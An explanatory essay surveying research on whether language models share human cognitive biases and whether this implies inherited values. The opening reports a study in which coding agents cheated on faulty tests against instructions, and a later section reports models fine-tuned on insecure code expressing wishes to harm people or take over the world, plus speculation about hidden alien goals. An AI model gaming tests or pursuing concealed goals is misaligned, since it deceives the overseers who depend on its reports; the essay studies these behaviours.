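Some newer models still copy behavior in other settings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming tasks with a faulty test. The agents could pass the test only by cheating, which the instructions forbade. Among agents using GPT-5.6 Luna, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents using Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. The teammate's code may have served as permission to cheat, but it also showed the agents a method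 that worked.

### People learn by imitation too

Copying doesn't by itself show that a model lacks preferences, because people also pick up preferences from each other. In *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity* (Pan, Mi and colleagues, 2026), 40 people chose between gambles and sure amounts before and after watching what they believed were another participant's choices. Their attitudes to risk moved toward those of the person they watched, and moved further when that person was cautious. A second group of 61 people showed the same pattern. Participants' pay depended partly on their choices, so they weren't just describing what someone else would do.

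People may be more selective than language models about what they learn from a choice. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box. The children then picked which of three toys the squirrel liked. They did this twice, with different toys the second time. When only 18% of the toys in the box were of the kind the squirrel took, children picked that kind 1.67 times out of 2 on average. When the box held nothing else, they picked it 0.96 times, not significantly more than chance. They seem to have understood that taking the only thing available is weak evidence of what someone likes. ChatGPT-4o didn't similarly allow for the larger amount of Tenits.

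Adults also sometimes read too much into uninformative behavior. In an experiment reported in *The Social Explanatory Styles Questionnaire*, people judged a writer's attitude to affirmative action from a text for or against it. The text's position shifted their judgments by 2.0 standard deviations when the writer had chosen the position, and by 0.84 when the writer had no choice. Study 2 therefore can't show that the models' error is different from the human one without giving people the same problem.

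People can also choose whom to imitate. *A Rational Framework for Group-Based Selective Social Learning* describes how a learner can infer what others want and use this to decide whom to learn from. For example, someone who hates risk has little reason to copy a gambler. In the currency and coin-toss studies, the models had no information about the people they copied except their choices, so the studies can't show whether models are selective in this way.

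Whether the copied preference is a value depends more on how long it lasts. Vaid found that after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect disappeared with the conversation. Pan and colleagues measured people's attitudes only within one experiment, so their results don't show lasting change in people either. Pretraining changes a model permanently, though, and imitation at that stage could leave a lasting preference. Detecting such a preference would require testing the model's choices when the prompt contains no one to imitate.

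## Whether the same bias comes from the same process

A model and a person can show the same bias for different reasons, so comparing their answers isn't enough to tell whether they share the process behind it. Two students, for example, can give the same wrong answer because both misread the question or because one copied the other, and seating them apart would show which. Researchers have looked at how the answers change with experience, which steps go wrong, how much work the answers take, and what happens inside the network.

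*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that a test of outputs alone would give the same score to a system that thinks and one that doesn't if their answers matched. It also criticizes some researchers for assuming functionalism without defending it. Functionalism is the view that a mental process is defined by what it does, whatever it is made of, so a language model could in principle share a process with a brain. But functionalists usually care about what the internal steps do as well as the final answer, so they need evidence about those steps too.

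Even the models' answers match people's only partly. On the text experiments that Wu and colleagues collected, the best model accounted for 59% of the variation in people's average answers, while the average answers of one half of the human participants accounted for 93% of the variation in the other half's.

### Learning from rare events

Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had people and two small models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, choose between two options 100 times. They weren't told the odds, but after each choice they saw how many points each option gave. In one task, option A always gave 0 points. Option B gave 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise, for an average loss of 0.1 points. People still chose B 71% of the time, and the models chose it 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model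 and on how the prompt presented past rounds.

In another task, option B usually lost 1 point but occasionally gained 10, which made it the better choice. People chose it only 28% of the time, and the models between 14% and 49%. Both people and models behaved as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight.

The models and people reacted very differently to single outcomes. After option B lost 10 points, the models mostly avoided it for one round and then went back to it. In people, the influence of a rare outcome was weakest three rounds later and then grew again. Earlier studies found that this influence peaks after about 12 to 15 rounds. Surprises also made people, but none of the models, more likely to switch options, even when the surprise was a reason not to. People who had just chosen A picked B next 48% of the time if B had gained 1 point, but 58% of the time if it had lost 10.

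Horowitz and Plonsky suggest that people look for patterns in the outcomes, even when there are none, while the models mostly choose whichever option paid more in the last round. When one option pays more in nine rounds out of ten, this rule picks it 90% of the time, so it produces an apparent neglect of rare losses without estimating how likely they are. The rule matched 78% to 91% of the models' choices on average, compared with 67% of people's.

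When GPT-4o mini saw past rounds as a conversation, however, its choices in the task with the rare gain matched a different rule 92% of the time: stay with an option after a gain and switch otherwise. Since A never paid anything and B usually lost, following this rule mostly means alternating between them. The model may therefore have chosen B 49% of the time for reasons unrelated to rare events. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may learn differently.

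### Where word problems go wrong

Opedal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving as Human Learners?*, divided solving an arithmetic word problem into three steps: understanding the text, planning the calculation and carrying it out. For each step, they chose something that children find difficult and wrote 500 pairs of new problems to test whether it is also difficult for models.

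- **Understanding.** Alice has 5 apples, and the question is how many Bob has. "Bob has 3 fewer apples than Alice" is easier than "Alice has 3 more apples than Bob", because "more" suggests adding when the answer requires subtracting.
- **Planning.** Children find it easier to work out how many apples Alice has left after giving 3 away than to compare her apples with Bob's, although both calculations are 5 − 3.
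- **Calculating.** 22 − 3 is harder than 5 − 3 because it involves borrowing from the tens column. The tests used three-digit numbers, so that the answers would not be familiar facts.

The table shows the accuracy of two models that reasoned step by step, first on the version that is easier for children and then on the harder one.

| Source of difficulty | Llama 2 70B Chat | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
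| Misleading "more" or "fewer" | 82.8% → 61.4% | 90.4% → 72.4% |
| Comparing instead of giving away | 99.0% → 76.2% | 99.2% → 91.4% |
| Carrying or borrowing | 97.0% → 95.8% | 99.6% → 99.6% |

Across 23 combinations of model and prompt, misleading wording significantly lowered accuracy in 20, and framing the problem as a comparison did so in 21. Carrying made a significant difference in only one. Easy sums can't fully explain why carrying mattered so rarely, because the pretrained Mistral 7B got only about 72% right with or without carrying when it answered directly. Some of the smaller Llama models did 5 to 7 points worse with carrying, so it may have a weak effect on them.

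Carrying is hard for people partly because it uses working memory, which holds numbers in mind during a calculation. Models may not have the same limit. Opedal and colleagues think that models most likely picked up the other two difficulties from their training text. In three public collections of word problems, they found 15 comparisons with the easier wording and 3 with the harder one. They also found about 260 problems about giving or receiving, but only 18 about comparing. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 Turbo only to correct the language of problems, it sometimes changed the harder wording into the easier one.

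If this explanation is right, a child may fail because the harder wording takes an extra mental step, while a model may fail because that wording is rare in its training data. The two causes would still be connected, since people may write problems in the form they find easier. Opedal and colleagues couldn't check the models' actual training data, and they don't rule out that models and people understand these problems in similar ways.

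### Longer reasoning against stereotypes

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) uses response speed to detect associations that people may not admit to. In one version, people press one key for men's names and words about careers, and another key for women's names and words about family. The pairings then switch, so that men's names share a key with words about family. If people become slower, psychologists infer that they associate men with careers and women with family.

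*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) adapts the Implicit Association Test by counting the tokens a model writes while reasoning. The prompt tells the model which group goes with which category and then asks it to sort a name. In one example, a model used 64 tokens to place "Steve" under career when the instructions paired men with careers, and 192 to place him under family when they paired men with family. Both answers followed the instructions, so the answers alone would not have shown a difference.

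OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more reasoning tokens on average when the pairing went against the usual association. The difference was significant in nine of ten tests, with effects of 0.53 to 1.26 standard deviations, similar in size to those in people. DeepSeek-R1 showed smaller effects in eight tests. In all six tests about race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead used more tokens when the instructions followed the stereotype. Its reasoning often discussed bias and frequently identified the task as an IAT. Lee and Lai attribute the reversal to its safety training, though they found that the discussion of bias did not readily explain the token counts.

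Token counts are useful because they measure the work behind an answer, but they don't measure the same thing as human response speed. People taking the IAT have to answer too quickly to think carefully, whereas the models had no time limit and the token count measures how long they deliberated. A model may also write more whenever a task is unusual, as o1 did with acronyms made from second letters. Lee and Lai's models likewise used more tokens to pair insects with pleasant words than to pair flowers with them.

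*The First Impression Problem* suggests one mechanism. It reports that a reasoning model guesses the answer immediately and tends to reason for too long when its later steps conflict with that guess. This is roughly like a person hesitating between a habit and an instruction. The same mechanism would apply to any learned association, so the extra tokens are better evidence that the models learned the stereotype than that they have anything like a human prejudice.

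Deliberation can also weaken such associations in a model's answers. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), turning on reasoning reduced implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings. The effect differed between social and non-social associations, so a general benefit of thinking longer explains only part of the effect at most. Training that teaches models to be careful about stereotypes could explain the difference.

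### A formula for incoherent probabilities

People's probability judgments often contradict each other. Suppose A means that a day in England is rainy and B means that it is cold. A day that is rainy or cold is either rainy, or cold without being rainy, so

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B) = 0.

When people judge these probabilities separately, the result is usually above zero. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found the same in four models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, using 24 pairs of events. In both people and models, the error depended on how many more terms the equation adds than it subtracts. Equations that add and subtract the same number of terms averaged near zero, and those with two extra added terms had larger errors than those with one.

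Zhu and Griffiths explain this with the Bayesian Sampler, an account that psychologists developed for people. It proposes that a person judging the chance of rain brings to mind N examples of days and counts the rainy ones. A small sample is unreliable, so the person moderates the count with a prior expectation, which works like adding β imaginary rainy days and β imaginary dry ones. If the person's underlying probability is θ, the average judgment is

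(Nθ + β) ÷ (N + 2β).

Suppose N is 10 and β is 1, and the underlying probabilities are 50% for rain, 20% for cold without rain and 70% for either. These are coherent, because 50 + 20 − 70 = 0. The average judgments are 50%, 25% and 66.7%, so the same sum gives 8.3 percentage points instead of 0. In general, each term carries an extra β ÷ (N + 2β), and these extras cancel only when the equation adds and subtracts the same number of terms. On this account, the incoherence is a side effect of a sensible way to handle small samples.

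The Bayesian Sampler also predicts that when someone repeats a judgment, the answers will vary most for probabilities near 50%. The variance is Nθ(1 − θ) ÷ (N + 2β)². Zhu and Griffiths asked the models each question five times and found this pattern too. Larger models were more coherent and varied less.

Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that a rival account fits the models' answers equally well. In this account, people sometimes misread an example, counting a rainy day as dry or the reverse, and don't use a prior. If they misread with probability d, their average judgment is (1 − 2d)θ + d. When d is 1/12, this gives exactly the same averages as the Bayesian Sampler in the example above. Zhu and Griffiths prefer the Bayesian account because, under certain assumptions, predicting the next word is mathematically equivalent to inferring a hidden cause of the text and predicting from it, but they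 present this connection as a conjecture.

Someone who answered 50% to every question would also show this pattern of errors, as Zhu and Griffiths point out. The pattern in the variance is partly unavoidable, because answers that average close to 0% or 100% have little room to vary. The shared formula therefore shows that people's and models' answers both shift toward the middle of the scale, but not that models draw samples or use a prior as people might.

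Incoherence persists in newer models. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on a related rule of probability and found that the most and least coherent differed by a factor of about 4.5. Persistent incoherence was limited to particular questions and unrelated to how long a model reasoned. A general pull toward the middle does not easily explain errors that depend so much on the question.

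### Probing and steering

Researchers can also look for a bias in a model's activations. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell from the activations which of two kinds of prompt the model is reading. If it succeeds on new prompts, the activations contain information about the difference. Steering changes the activations while the model is working. Researchers average the activations for prompts that encourage a bias, subtract the average for prompts that discourage it, and call the result v. They then replace the activations h with

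h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the push away from the bias.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, applied both methods to Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They studied four groups of biases, including errors of judgment such as anchoring and a tendency to choose the first option. The probes were right 97.8% of the time on average, but a probe from one model was right 49.7% of the time on the other, no better than guessing. Steering each model with its own directions reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%.

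It is uncertain whether these directions represent the biases. In an early version of the experiment, only the control prompts included advice to think carefully, and the probes had mostly learned to detect that advice. The researchers then gave both prompts advice of the same form. For example, one prompt included the advice that items listed first may deserve closer consideration, and the other included the advice that order does not reliably indicate quality. A probe could still succeed by distinguishing the two pieces of advice, without detecting whether the model was about to give a biased answer.

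Part of the reduction in bias from steering may come from disturbing the model, whatever the direction. Random directions also reduced bias, and the learned ones did only 1.6% better. A direction learned from one group of biases worked about as well on the others. In Qwen, steering against errors of judgment also lowered performance on other tests by 19 percentage points.

Bertolazzi and colleagues' work on belief bias is stronger evidence because they derived their directions from the models' own answers about validity and plausibility. But neither study compared the models' activations with measurements from people.

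### Centaur's predictions and its critics

Centaur is the model in which Cheung and colleagues found no omission bias. Binz, Akata and colleagues built it by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025). They held out a tenth of the participants for testing.

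The researchers scored predictions with a logarithmic penalty, so lower scores are better. Centaur scored 0.44, compared with 0.58 for Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. A score of 0.44 is equivalent to assigning a probability of about 64% to each choice people made, and a score of 0.56 is equivalent to assigning about 57%. Centaur beat the specialized models in all but one experiment.

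It also predicted choices better than Llama when a familiar task had a new story, and in logical reasoning, which its tuning data did not include. Its uncertainty about a choice helped predict how long people took to make it. Its activations also predicted people's brain activity better than Llama's did, although the correlation improved by only about 0.007 for people reading sentences.

Critics question what Centaur learned from the choices. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that Centaur beat the specialized models even without any description of the task, but that on other tasks it did worse than those models when the researchers removed the history of earlier choices. People's earlier choices often predict their later ones. If people repeated their last choice 80% of the time, a model that used only this pattern, with no information about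 the payoffs, would score 0.50, better than the specialized models' average.

*Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* describes similar tests that removed the instructions, removed all the context or gave misleading instructions. A person couldn't do the task properly in any of these conditions, so a model that still predicts the usual choices must be using other clues. The critics conclude that Centaur relies on statistical regularities in the data more than on the instructions.

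In one kind of test, Binz and colleagues had Centaur take part in experiments itself, so its history contained its own earlier choices instead of a real person's. In a task with two slot machines, it earned about as much as people and explored uncertain options to a similar degree. This is better evidence of humanlike behavior than predicting a person's next choice, but Centaur had been trained on human data from these kinds of tasks.

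Other objections concern human limits. *Centaur: A model without a theory* says that Centaur lacks the basic constraints of human cognition and behaves implausibly after simple changes to an experiment. In a news article, O'Grady (2025) reports critics' complaints that it can recall far more digits than people can and react at superhuman speed. A model of human memory should reproduce its failures too, even if this makes the model less capable.

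Pirolli and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not Even Wrong* that Centaur is a step toward a unified model of behavior, but not of cognition. A model like this can still help psychologists find explanations. Binz and colleagues looked for cases where Centaur predicted people's choices between products well and a simple theory did not. They used these cases to revise the theory, which then fitted the data as well as Centaur did. The revised theory is a proposal about how people weigh expert ratings, and it could be correct even if Centaur weighs them differently.

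### Support for a shared process

Among these biases, belief bias has the best evidence that people and models use a similar process. People and models struggle with many of the same arguments, both usually do better with more deliberation, and the models' activations link plausibility with validity. The similarity is still only general, since a model could have learned that link from text and a person from experience.

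For stereotypes, the token counts show that learned associations affect how some models reach their answers as well as the answers themselves. The evidence on incoherent probabilities is weaker, because the formula that fits both people and models doesn't identify the process in either. Models make errors like children's when wording is misleading, but they may plausibly do so for a separate reason, which is that such wording is rare. The neglect of rare events is the clearest case of people and models making similar choices through different processes, at least in the two models tested.

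Framing, loss aversion and omission bias are more relevant to values. Researchers studying them have mostly measured models' choices, and sometimes the probabilities models assign to those choices, but have not shown that models reach them by the same process as people.

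## Whether inherited biases are evidence of inherited values

If language models pick up people's mistakes from human writing, they may pick up people's values in the same way. This hope matters to people who worry about advanced AI, because a system that already cares about roughly what people care about should be easier to make safe than one that doesn't. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

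1. Language models acquire human tendencies that nobody chose to teach them, including cognitive biases.
2. These tendencies go deeper than wording. They affect how a model reaches its answers and what it chooses.
3. The text that carries people's biases also carries their values.
4. So models have probably acquired human values too.

The argument is that if language models learned human biases from their training text, they probably learned human values from it too. This conclusion could be false even if all the premises are true. The argument's strength depends on how similar biases and values are, and on whether the models' biases came from people.

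### Where the argument comes from

Some of the ideas behind this argument come from the AI researchers Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, but neither asserted all of it.

In *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, Turner (2022) argues that evolution is very unlikely to have wired people's values into the brain directly. To hardwire care for your family, genes would have to build a circuit that detects when you think about them and makes you care. But a brain learns the concept of family after birth, and genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent it. In people born blind, the brain develops a very different layout. A circuit wired to a concept's usual place would miss it, yet blind people care about others as sighted people do.

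Turner's list of things that genes can't directly detect includes both values and biases. It includes noticing a sunk cost, and noticing that a decision involves probabilities and then applying the framing effect. Turner infers that values and biases both develop from fairly simple inborn machinery, such as rewards for certain sensations, combined with learning. In August 2022, Turner estimated a 3% chance that genes directly access several such thoughts.

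One reader objected that animals had systems for regulating hunger and fear long before they had large brains. The newer parts of the brain learn to predict signals from these older systems, which may let genes influence quite abstract concepts. Another reader doubted that framing and sunk costs belonged on the list, because they could result from shortcuts that any mind with limited computing power has to take. *The heritability of human values* uses research on how genes contribute to differences between people to criticize Turner and Pope's wider theory. But a value can be partly heritable without genes specifying it directly, since genes could instead affect which experiences a person finds rewarding.

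If Turner is right, a learning system can acquire values, which helps the optimistic argument. But Turner's essay makes no claim about language models' biases, and Turner doesn't say that reading is enough to acquire values. On Turner's account, people's values depend on inborn rewards as well as experience. A model in pretraining has no hunger or pain, and pretraining adjusts it only to predict text better.

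In 2023, Pope replied to an interview with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky had said that possible minds vary enormously and that all human minds occupy a tiny part of that range. Pope answered that the minds people are likely to build vary much less, because few learning methods work well and developers train most systems on human text. Pope expected this text to make AI systems more like people than similar learning methods alone would. Pope also argued that a tendency is easier to train into a model when the data contain more examples of it, and human text contains many examples of people acting on human values.

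That comes close to premise 3, but Pope argued from learning methods and data, not from cognitive biases. Pope also noted that when a prompt gives a GPT model some influence over its future training text, the model chooses as the character in the prompt would, which fits the view that models play roles.

In online debates in 2023, some people took models' humanlike biases as confirmation that training on text distills human thought. Critics replied that a system trained to predict what people write would reproduce their errors however it worked internally.

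### Predicting an error without sharing it

Yudkowsky had made this reply in more detail in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023). An actress who knows you well enough to predict your mistakes can play you on stage and make them at the right moments, but her performance doesn't show that she is as error-prone as you are. Yudkowsky argued that pretraining similarly teaches a model to predict human error, which is different from being prone to it.

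Yudkowsky also argues that predicting people's text is harder than being a person. Someone who makes up a nonsense word can write anything, but a predictor has to work out which word that person will choose. Some text takes its author days to write, but a model must predict each word in a fixed number of steps. Internet text includes the results of scientific experiments, which people could write down only after doing the experiments. Because the task is both harder than being human and different from it, he thinks it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as people do.

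The essay is about errors, but its reasoning also applies to values. To predict a jealous husband's letters, a model has to represent jealousy and what it makes people write, but it doesn't have to be jealous. Pretraining text includes writing by racists and by people who spent their lives fighting racism. A model learns to predict both, which it can't do by adopting every author's values.

One good objection in the comments on the essay is that a system's training task doesn't determine what kind of thing the system becomes. The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* that people are predictors too, at the level where the description fits AI. Brains learn partly by predicting what they will sense next, and people still have values, so training by prediction can't rule out values on its own.

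The other objection concerns the difficulty of the training task. Yudkowsky confirmed in the comments that the point was about ability, in that the task keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. This can be true of a system with any values. As one reader pointed out, whether models think differently from people depends on whether the task is different, and much less on how hard it is.

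The actress example shows that a model could reproduce a bias without sharing it, so the argument needs premise 2. It doesn't show that models work this way. A model might predict human errors with the same process it uses for its own answers, since a separate process for each kind of writer may be wasteful. One way to test this is to have a model predict text that no person wrote, such as the output of a computer program. Careless human slips would be wrong predictions there, so a model that made them would have the weakness itself.

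Some evidence supports premise 2. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that models represent an argument's validity and its plausibility in similar ways, a similarity that goes beyond wording. The effect of choice on GPT-4o's opinion of Putin may also be evidence. Steven Lehr, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette that the influence of earlier text doesn't explain it, although knowledge of how people behave could.

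### Biases that may not come from people

According to Premise 1, biases are human tendencies that a model acquired. But some biases could arise in any system that learns from limited information, in which case they wouldn't show that the model had inherited anything.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst defended a version of this idea in *ChatGPT challenges the case for human irrationality* (2023). He gave GPT-4 a list of 34 pairs of American cities and asked which city in each pair had more people. Its average confidence was 73%, but only 53% of its answers were right. When asked to invent the results of 500 fair coin tosses, it switched between heads and tails 61% of the time. People typically switch 60% of the time, while a real coin would switch about half the time.

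Like people, GPT-4 was also slow to revise its estimates. It was given a sequence of red and green marbles drawn from a bag that was either mostly red or mostly green. The sequence contained ten of each color, so the final probability that the bag was mostly red should have been 50%. GPT-4's estimate was 61.5% when the early marbles were mostly red and 35% when they were mostly green.

Psychologists have used some cognitive biases to argue that people don't reason with probabilities. Dorst replies that GPT-4 is a highly optimized system built on probabilities and shows the same biases, so these biases may be side effects of a good way of handling uncertainty. If so, a capable learner might develop them even if people had never had them.

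The most obvious objection is that GPT-4 was predicting human text, so the biases belonged to the text. Dorst answers that GPT-4 would then be about as smart as an average internet user, but it did far better than that on law school admission tests. Dorst asks why, if it could pick out the right answers on those tests, it couldn't do the same on the conjunction problem. One commenter replied that models predict the particular writer the context suggests rather than an average user, and a test question may suggest a good student.

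The tests were also small, and Dorst chose cities of similar size, which makes the questions unusually hard and overconfidence easier to find. Newer models are also evidence against the stronger claim that these errors are signs of good reasoning, because the best ones now avoid many classic reasoning errors while being better at almost everything else.

*Metacognitive Myopia in LLMs* (2024) argues that bias comes partly from how models compute, and that explanations based only on human raters or the choice of training data miss this cause. The term "metacognitive myopia" comes from research on people who use the information in front of them without checking how good it is. Suppose a model was trained on ten times as much text about a majority group as about a minority, and most of the text about each was positive. The model might rate the majority more highly simply because its training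 data contained more praise for it. A person could make the same mistake for the same reason, so a model could share this bias with people without having copied it from them.

### The model and the character

The writer known as janus proposed in the 2022 essay "Simulators" that a pretrained model is like a simulation that can contain many people. On this view, goals belong to the simulated people rather than to the simulation. *Janus' Simulators*, Alexander's explanation of the essay, contrasts this with the kinds of AI described in earlier theories, such as an agent with a built-in goal.

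In a 2023 article, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues similarly described chatbots as playing roles. In their example of a guessing game, a chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object that fits equally well, because it had never settled on one. A chatbot could explain its moral choices in the same way, by finding a principle that fits what it has already said.

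In a more recent account, *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the character a larger role. They compare a pretrained model to a novelist, who has to understand the psychology of many characters. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, which they call the Assistant. They think it is reasonable to talk about the Assistant's beliefs and preferences, even if it is misleading to attribute them to the underlying model.

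This suggests another way for human values to reach a chatbot. Pretraining teaches the model about people who have values, and later training makes it usually behave as one such character. The character's values would then guide the chatbot's choices, even though pretraining alone would not have given the model any settled values.

The account fits some traits that developers probably did not intend. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to be worse when it did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained the human taste for sugar by referring to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending machine business, told a customer it would make a delivery in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie.

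These examples support premise 1, but the blazer example shows that an inherited trait can imply little else about a model. The model had learned how a human shopkeeper might talk and applied it to itself, although it had no body. A model could likewise learn to express concern for others without caring about them, so its expressions of concern have to be tested against what it does.

Marks and colleagues describe one such test. The prompt shows a user who is about to flip a coin to decide which of two tasks Claude will do. One task is harmless, such as calculating a probability with dice, and the other is harmful, such as planning to poison a city's water. The text stops just before the result, and the model continues it. In one case, where heads meant the harmless task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions with different tasks and with heads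 and tails swapped, the model gave its preferred outcome a much higher probability than the other.

The model was completing the user's message, so its preferences affected its predictions even when it wasn't writing as the Assistant. A habit of giving polite answers doesn't easily explain this. But the pretrained version of the same model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%, as it should for a fair coin, so the preference appeared after pretraining, as omission bias did in Llama. Tuning may have drawn on what the model had already learned about people's objections to poisoning cities, but pretraining alone hadn't made this affect its predictions here.

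Other experiments show how easily the character can change. Training a model to write insecure code that users didn't request can also make it express a wish to harm people or take over the world. This doesn't happen when the users' prompts in the training data explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that a programmer who secretly adds security flaws is probably malicious, while one who writes them on request is only following instructions. Training on the secret flaws therefore makes a malicious character more likely.

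Another team linked this change in GPT-4o to a pattern of activity that also occurs when the model processes quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. The model thus appears to have learned both the villain and the helpful assistant from human writing. A reader's comment on *The persona selection model* distinguishes a model's understanding of a human concept from the circuitry that determines which author it simulates. A model can understand "virtuous" about as well as people do and still simulate an author who isn't virtuous.

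Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant character explains everything a chatbot does. At one extreme, the underlying model has no goals and only simulates the character. At the other, it has alien goals and plays the Assistant as long as that serves them. Humanlike biases aren't enough to tell which is true, because a model with alien goals would show the same biases if it played the character well enough. The researchers see little sign of such hidden goals so far, but think that much more training after pretraining could create goals that don't belong to any character.

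A model may not need human values to be safe. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate people could cause human extinction, including two from Yudkowsky, and argue that all six fail. An accurate imitation of a decent person would behave decently even if it cared about nothing. This is less reassuring about current chatbots, because developers train them not only to imitate people but also to get results that people reward.

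### How much a shared bias should change your mind

The optimistic argument treats a humanlike bias as evidence for value transmission over surface copying. Bayes' rule gives a way to see how strong such evidence is:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the finding under value transmission ÷ its probability under surface copying).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose you think it equally likely that pretraining transmits values and that models only copy text. You expect a model to show a familiar framing effect with probability 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.8 under the second. If you then find the effect, the odds of value transmission become 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125 to 1, which is a probability of about 53%. Your estimate barely changes because you expected the effect under either hypothesis.

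Suppose a different test has a result with probability 0.6 under value transmission but only 0.1 under surface copying. If the odds were even beforehand, finding that result makes them 6 to 1 for value transmission, a probability of about 86%. The table also shows the case where the result doesn't appear.

| Finding | Probability under value transmission | Probability under surface copying | Value transmission if found | Value transmission if not found |
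|---|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar bias | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| A result that copying rarely produces | 0.6 | 0.1 | 86% | 31% |

Given these numbers, the absence of a familiar bias is stronger evidence against value transmission than its presence is for it. If models' humanlike framing effects count as evidence for value transmission, then the cases where models differ from people, such as their preference for change over the status quo, should count as evidence against it.

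Inherited biases aren't independent pieces of evidence, because a model that copies human text well would probably reproduce most of them. After the first few, each new one therefore adds less evidence. Ten independent biases, each with odds of 1.125 to 1, would raise the probability to about 76%. In the extreme case where the ten always appear together, finding all of them still leaves it at 53%.

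The calculation also leaves out a third possibility, that some biases arise separately in people and models. If all three hypotheses start out equally likely, and the framing effect has a probability of 0.8 under the new one, finding the effect raises the probability of value transmission from 33% to only 36%.

Copying would rarely lead a model to protect someone in a task whose wording doesn't resemble a moral dilemma. For example, a task might involve moving air between numbered tanks, where the fastest plan leaves one room without air and a separate table shows that someone is working there. If a model noticed this and chose a slower plan, although its instructions rewarded only speed, the choice would be hard to explain as repeating the usual judgment about a familiar story. The evidence would be stronger if the model did this in many differently worded tasks.

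Even this would not show that the value came from pretraining, because developers also train chatbots to avoid harm. Researchers would have to run the same test on the pretrained model, with enough examples for it to understand the task but none that showed anyone being careful. They would also have to check that the model wasn't just continuing a story about a considerate engineer. Good evidence is scarce, perhaps because pretrained models are the most relevant to the argument and the hardest to test.

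### When a bias expresses a value

Many biases are failures to act on one's values. Someone who keeps paying for a failing project because of the money already spent wants to use money well, and someone who ignores a base rate when interpreting a medical test wants to know if they are ill. Their behavior is a mistake because it frustrates these aims. A model can learn to make the same mistakes from reports of what people do without acquiring the aims.

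One way to separate lapses from values is to ask whether people would keep the tendency after noticing it. Most people wouldn't defend choosing a different disease program because the outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved. They might defend some loss aversion, since losing something can hurt more than never having had it. The same bias can express a value in one case and be a lapse in another, since many people would defend favoring their own children, but few would defend giving strangers more money for also liking Klee's paintings.

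Omission bias is the bias most likely to express a value. Someone who won't kill one person to save five may believe that people have a right not to be used in this way, and may still believe it after careful thought. If models had absorbed this belief, they would have inherited a value.

However, models' omission bias doesn't closely follow this belief, since they preferred inaction even when a moral rule required them to act. The evidence from Llama also suggests that the bias comes from later tuning. Omission bias therefore looks the most like a value but is among the biases with the weakest link to pretraining.

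The yes–no bias doesn't express a value, though in a moral dilemma a habit of answering "no" could be mistaken for caution. The bias can even override a model's own reasoning. When Marks and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it reasoned that this was correct, answered "No", and then apologized and said it was true. They suggest that the model expects the Assistant to be knowledgeable but also to answer "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because such questions look like tricks.

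Many humanlike errors have faded as models improved. An optimistic interpretation is that models are losing people's mistakes and keeping their values, which assumes that a model can have one without the other. If it can, finding the mistakes in earlier models was weak evidence that those models had human values.

### Less biased models are not always better deciders

Removing biases from a model could make it worse if some of them express values or serve a purpose. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* (Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi, 2026) questions two assumptions behind attempts to remove them: that the biases do no good, and that a model without them would be neutral.

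They argue against the first assumption that heuristics lead people to satisfactory decisions in many situations. A 10% mortality rate and a 90% survival rate describe the same outcome, but most people prefer a treatment described by its survival rate. A doctor may choose between these descriptions with the available alternatives in mind, so the patient can learn something from the choice. In ordinary conversation, the way someone describes an option often conveys what they think of it, so a listener who responds to the wording isn't always making a mistake.

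This defense is weaker when the wording carries no such information, as in an experiment where the researcher assigns the description at random. A company that writes "90% survival" to sell a treatment also exploits the patient's habit. A model that advises millions of people would be an attractive target for this, so sensitivity to framing could do more harm in a model than in one patient.

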